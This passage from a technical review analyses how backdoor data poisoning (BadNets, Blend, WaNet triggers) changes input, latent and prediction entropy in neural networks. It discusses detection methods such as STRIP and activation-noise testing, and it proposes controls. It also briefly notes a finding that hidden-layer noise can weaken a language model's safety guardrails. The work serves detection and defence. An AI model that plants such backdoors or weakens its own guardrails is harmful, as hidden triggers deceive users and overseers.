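Random poisoning is slightly different. Suppose that the attacker stamps each new image with probability ρ, regardless of its content, and let B again mark the trigger. The image and B together determine the result X′, so

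H(X′) ≤ H(X,B) = H(X) + H(B).

At ρ = 10%, entropy increases by at most 0.325 nats. This bound applies to the population from which poisoned images come. But in a data set of 60,000 distinct images, altering 10% of them in place normally leaves 60,000 distinct images, so the entropy stays at 11.0 nats.

The bound also covers triggers that differ from image to image, as long as the image determines the trigger. It does not cover triggers with additional randomness, which would make the inputs more varied. Placing a 3 × 3 patch at a random one of the 676 possible positions in a 28 × 28 image can add another ln 676 = 6.5 nats per triggered image, or 0.65 nats on average at ρ = 10%. Filling the patch with random grey levels could add 9 × ln 256 = 49.9 nats per triggered image.

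The *differential* entropy of a hidden layer can still rise, because it depends on the distances between the images' representations, whereas Shannon entropy depends only on the images' probabilities. If stamping moves the zeros away from the other digits in the latent space, the differential entropy can rise even though the number of distinct images is the same.

The published total rise in entropy was 0.1145, of which 0.0586 appeared when both models processed clean images. Input complexity cannot explain this half. The rest depended on the stamp, but may have occurred because the rectangle made zeros easier to distinguish from other digits.

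### Four sources of a rise, and why studies disagree

Latent entropy can rise for four reasons:

- **A separate cluster.** The trigger may move its inputs to a new region, which adds at most H(B) to the pooled entropy.
- **A wider spread within the groups.** Clean or triggered activations may become more varied, an effect with no such ceiling.
- **Different coordinates.** Two networks may represent the same information on different scales.
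- **Estimation error.** A smaller sample or a different estimator can change the result even if the distributions are identical.

All of these can also hide a rise or turn it into a fall, so the sign of a reported change depends on what the experimenter compares. Suppose that a neuron follows N(0,1) on clean inputs, while its triggered activations have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of ½. With ρ = 10%, one trigger gives four different answers:

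| Comparison with clean inputs | Change in entropy, in nats |
|---|---|
| Triggered inputs alone | −0.693 |
| Clean and triggered inputs pooled | +0.256 |
| The same pool, standardised to a variance of 1 | −0.458 |
| The same pool, in a second network whose activations are half as large | −0.437 |

The published studies differ in much the same way:

| Study | Quantity | Direction | Likely source |
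|---|---|---|---|
| Chacón and Najafirad | Joint entropy in two separate encoders | Up | Different coordinates, perhaps a clearer cluster |
| Zheng and colleagues | Standardised entropy of a backdoor neuron | Down | A separate cluster, seen after rescaling |
| Liu and colleagues, BadNets | Information about the image within the triggered group | Up | More variety within the group, partly because it contains ten original classes |
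| Liu and colleagues, Blend | The same | Down, almost to zero | A much narrower group |
| Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues | Entropy of a layer's states, triggered against clean images | Down | Narrower range of colours in the images, with a sample size that limits both values |

These results do not contradict one another. BadNets and Blend can add at most the same amount of entropy to the images, but they have opposite effects on Liu and colleagues' measure. This is hard to explain if the measure reflects input complexity.

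### Lower entropy under perturbation

Some of the clearest evidence of falling entropy comes from experiments that disturb the network or its inputs and observe the predictions. In STRIP (2019), the blending test mentioned earlier, a mix of two clean images usually produces an uncertain prediction. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03 nats. If a trigger still works after blending, the network still predicts the target class. With 98% on that class and the rest spread evenly over nine others, the entropy is only 0.14 nats.

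STRIP can detect a triggered image only if the trigger survives blending. Blending probably disrupts WaNet's subtle warp, which would explain why STRIP caught so few WaNet images in the tests by Li and colleagues. Low entropy is therefore a sign that a trigger is robust to blending, but it is weak evidence of how complex the triggered image is.

Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, disturbed the hidden layers instead. They kept the image and the weights fixed and added random noise after every activation function:

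ã = φ(z) + σξ,

where z is the layer's value before the non-linearity φ, ξ is standard normal noise and σ sets its strength. They usually ran each image through the network 1,000 times, recorded the top class each time and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution. For ImageNet they used 100 runs.

As σ grows, the input has less influence on the predicted class. Ren and colleagues proved that the class scores of a ReLU network are the sum of a noise term proportional to σ and a remainder whose size is at most a constant C. Suppose that, for a given draw of the noise, the top class leads the runner-up by δσ in the noise term. Every input then receives the same class once σ exceeds 2C/δ. If C = 10 and δ = 0.5, this happens above σ = 40. The distribution of classes over repeated draws then depends on the network and not on the image.

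Experiments showed that this distribution favours the target class, which the theorem does not imply. They covered five attacks (including BadNets and Blend) and three combinations of architecture and data set. Clean networks spread their predictions over many classes, while backdoored networks predicted the target class in the vast majority of runs, so their normalised entropy was close to zero. For example, if 99% of runs on a 100-class data set predicted the target class and the rest were spread evenly over the other classes, the entropy would be 0.10 nats, about 2% of the maximum of 4.61.

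This result shows especially clearly that prediction entropy differs from input complexity, because the effect does not require a trigger in the image. It also shows that prediction entropy differs from latent entropy. Once noise dominates a layer of 512 neurons, doubling σ adds about 512 × ln 2 = 355 nats to the layer's differential entropy, while the entropy of the predictions can stay close to zero.

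Ren and colleagues suggest that the target class takes up a disproportionate share of a backdoored network's internal representation. In line with this, the predictions of deeper convolutional networks with a BadNets backdoor concentrated more strongly on the target class than those of shallower ones. The effect was also weaker in DeiT, a vision transformer. As the noise increased, DeiT's predictions first concentrated on the target class, then partly spread out again.

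Class imbalance might also explain part of the concentration. Relabelling triggered images enlarges the target class, which receives 19% of the labels at ρ = 10% in a data set with ten initially equal classes. Training a network on clean images with the same class sizes would show how much of the concentration comes from this imbalance.

Where the noise enters also matters. Strong noise in the *image* tended to make one class dominate in clean networks, so low entropy alone does not indicate a backdoor. Ren and colleagues also did not find that image noise directed backdoored networks to the target class. *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (2020), which Chacón and Najafirad also cite in support of their view of complexity, however, reports that the target class acts as a "sink" for predictions on noisy images. The results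 might differ because the sink attracts high-confidence predictions in particular, whereas Ren and colleagues counted every top prediction. In either case, a sink lowers output entropy and is not evidence of more complex inputs.

Few comparable entropy measurements exist for language models. Ren and colleagues cite a finding that noise in a language model's hidden activations can weaken its safety guardrails, but that finding concerns behaviour and does not show whether a backdoor raises or lowers entropy.

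### Controls that would isolate complexity

A first step would be to use the same encoder for both sets of inputs. The full design has two encoders, one clean and one backdoored, and passes both clean and stamped images through each. The effect specific to the backdoor is then

[h(stamped) − h(clean)] in the backdoored encoder − [h(stamped) − h(clean)] in the clean encoder.

If an invertible matrix relates the two coordinate systems, its effect cancels within each bracket. Chacón and Najafirad published three of the four values needed, but not the entropy of stamped images in the clean encoder. If stamping also raised the entropy by about 0.056 in that encoder, the rectangle, rather than poisoned training, would account for the within-encoder rise.

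A harmless patch would separate the effect of unusual pixels from that of the hidden rule. The experimenter would stamp it on a random tenth of the training images and keep their correct labels, so the network would see the patch as often as a trigger but have no reason to associate it with a class. Grosse and colleagues used a weaker control. Their pattern was absent from training, so it differed from the trigger in familiarity as well as in meaning. With that pattern, accuracy on the true labels was still 89%, and only 9% of the images received the attacker's label.

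Random labels on the stamped images would test task complexity. Merely shuffling labels among the triggered images of an all-to-one attack would do nothing, because they all have the same label. The experimenter would instead draw each label at random from the ten classes. For the 60,000 MNIST images and a one-pixel patch on 10% of them, the three training sets compare as follows:

| Labels of the stamped images | Added image entropy, at most | Added task complexity, whole data set |
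|---|---|---|
| Correct (harmless patch) | 0.325 nats per image | Close to zero |
| Target class (backdoor) | 0.325 nats per image | About 9 nats plus a constant |
| Random | 0.325 nats per image | About 13,800 nats |

The images are identical in all three cases, but task complexity differs by a factor of more than a thousand between the last two. If latent entropy rose equally in all three, the pixels would be the likely cause. If it depended on task complexity, random labels should raise it far more than the backdoor does. A rise only in the backdoored networks would suggest that the learned rule is the cause.

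Existing results suggest that random labels and backdoors have opposite effects on how stable predictions are under noise. Ren and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing shares of random labels, then measured how much noise they had to add to the activations before a network predicted an image's original class at most half the time. The average amount fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. Memorisation thus made predictions less stable, whereas Grosse and colleagues found that a trigger made them more stable. The comparison is imperfect because Grosse and colleagues added noise to the images rather than the activations, and random labels had no consistent effect when Ren and colleagues did the same.

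Finally, each condition needs several training runs with different starting weights. If poisoning has no effect, a single backdoored network still has a 50% chance of having higher entropy than a single clean one. With five of each, the chance that all five backdoored networks rank above all five clean ones is 0.4% (1 in 252). The unit of comparison has to be the trained network, because measuring more images reduces sampling error but does not show how much entropy varies between networks.
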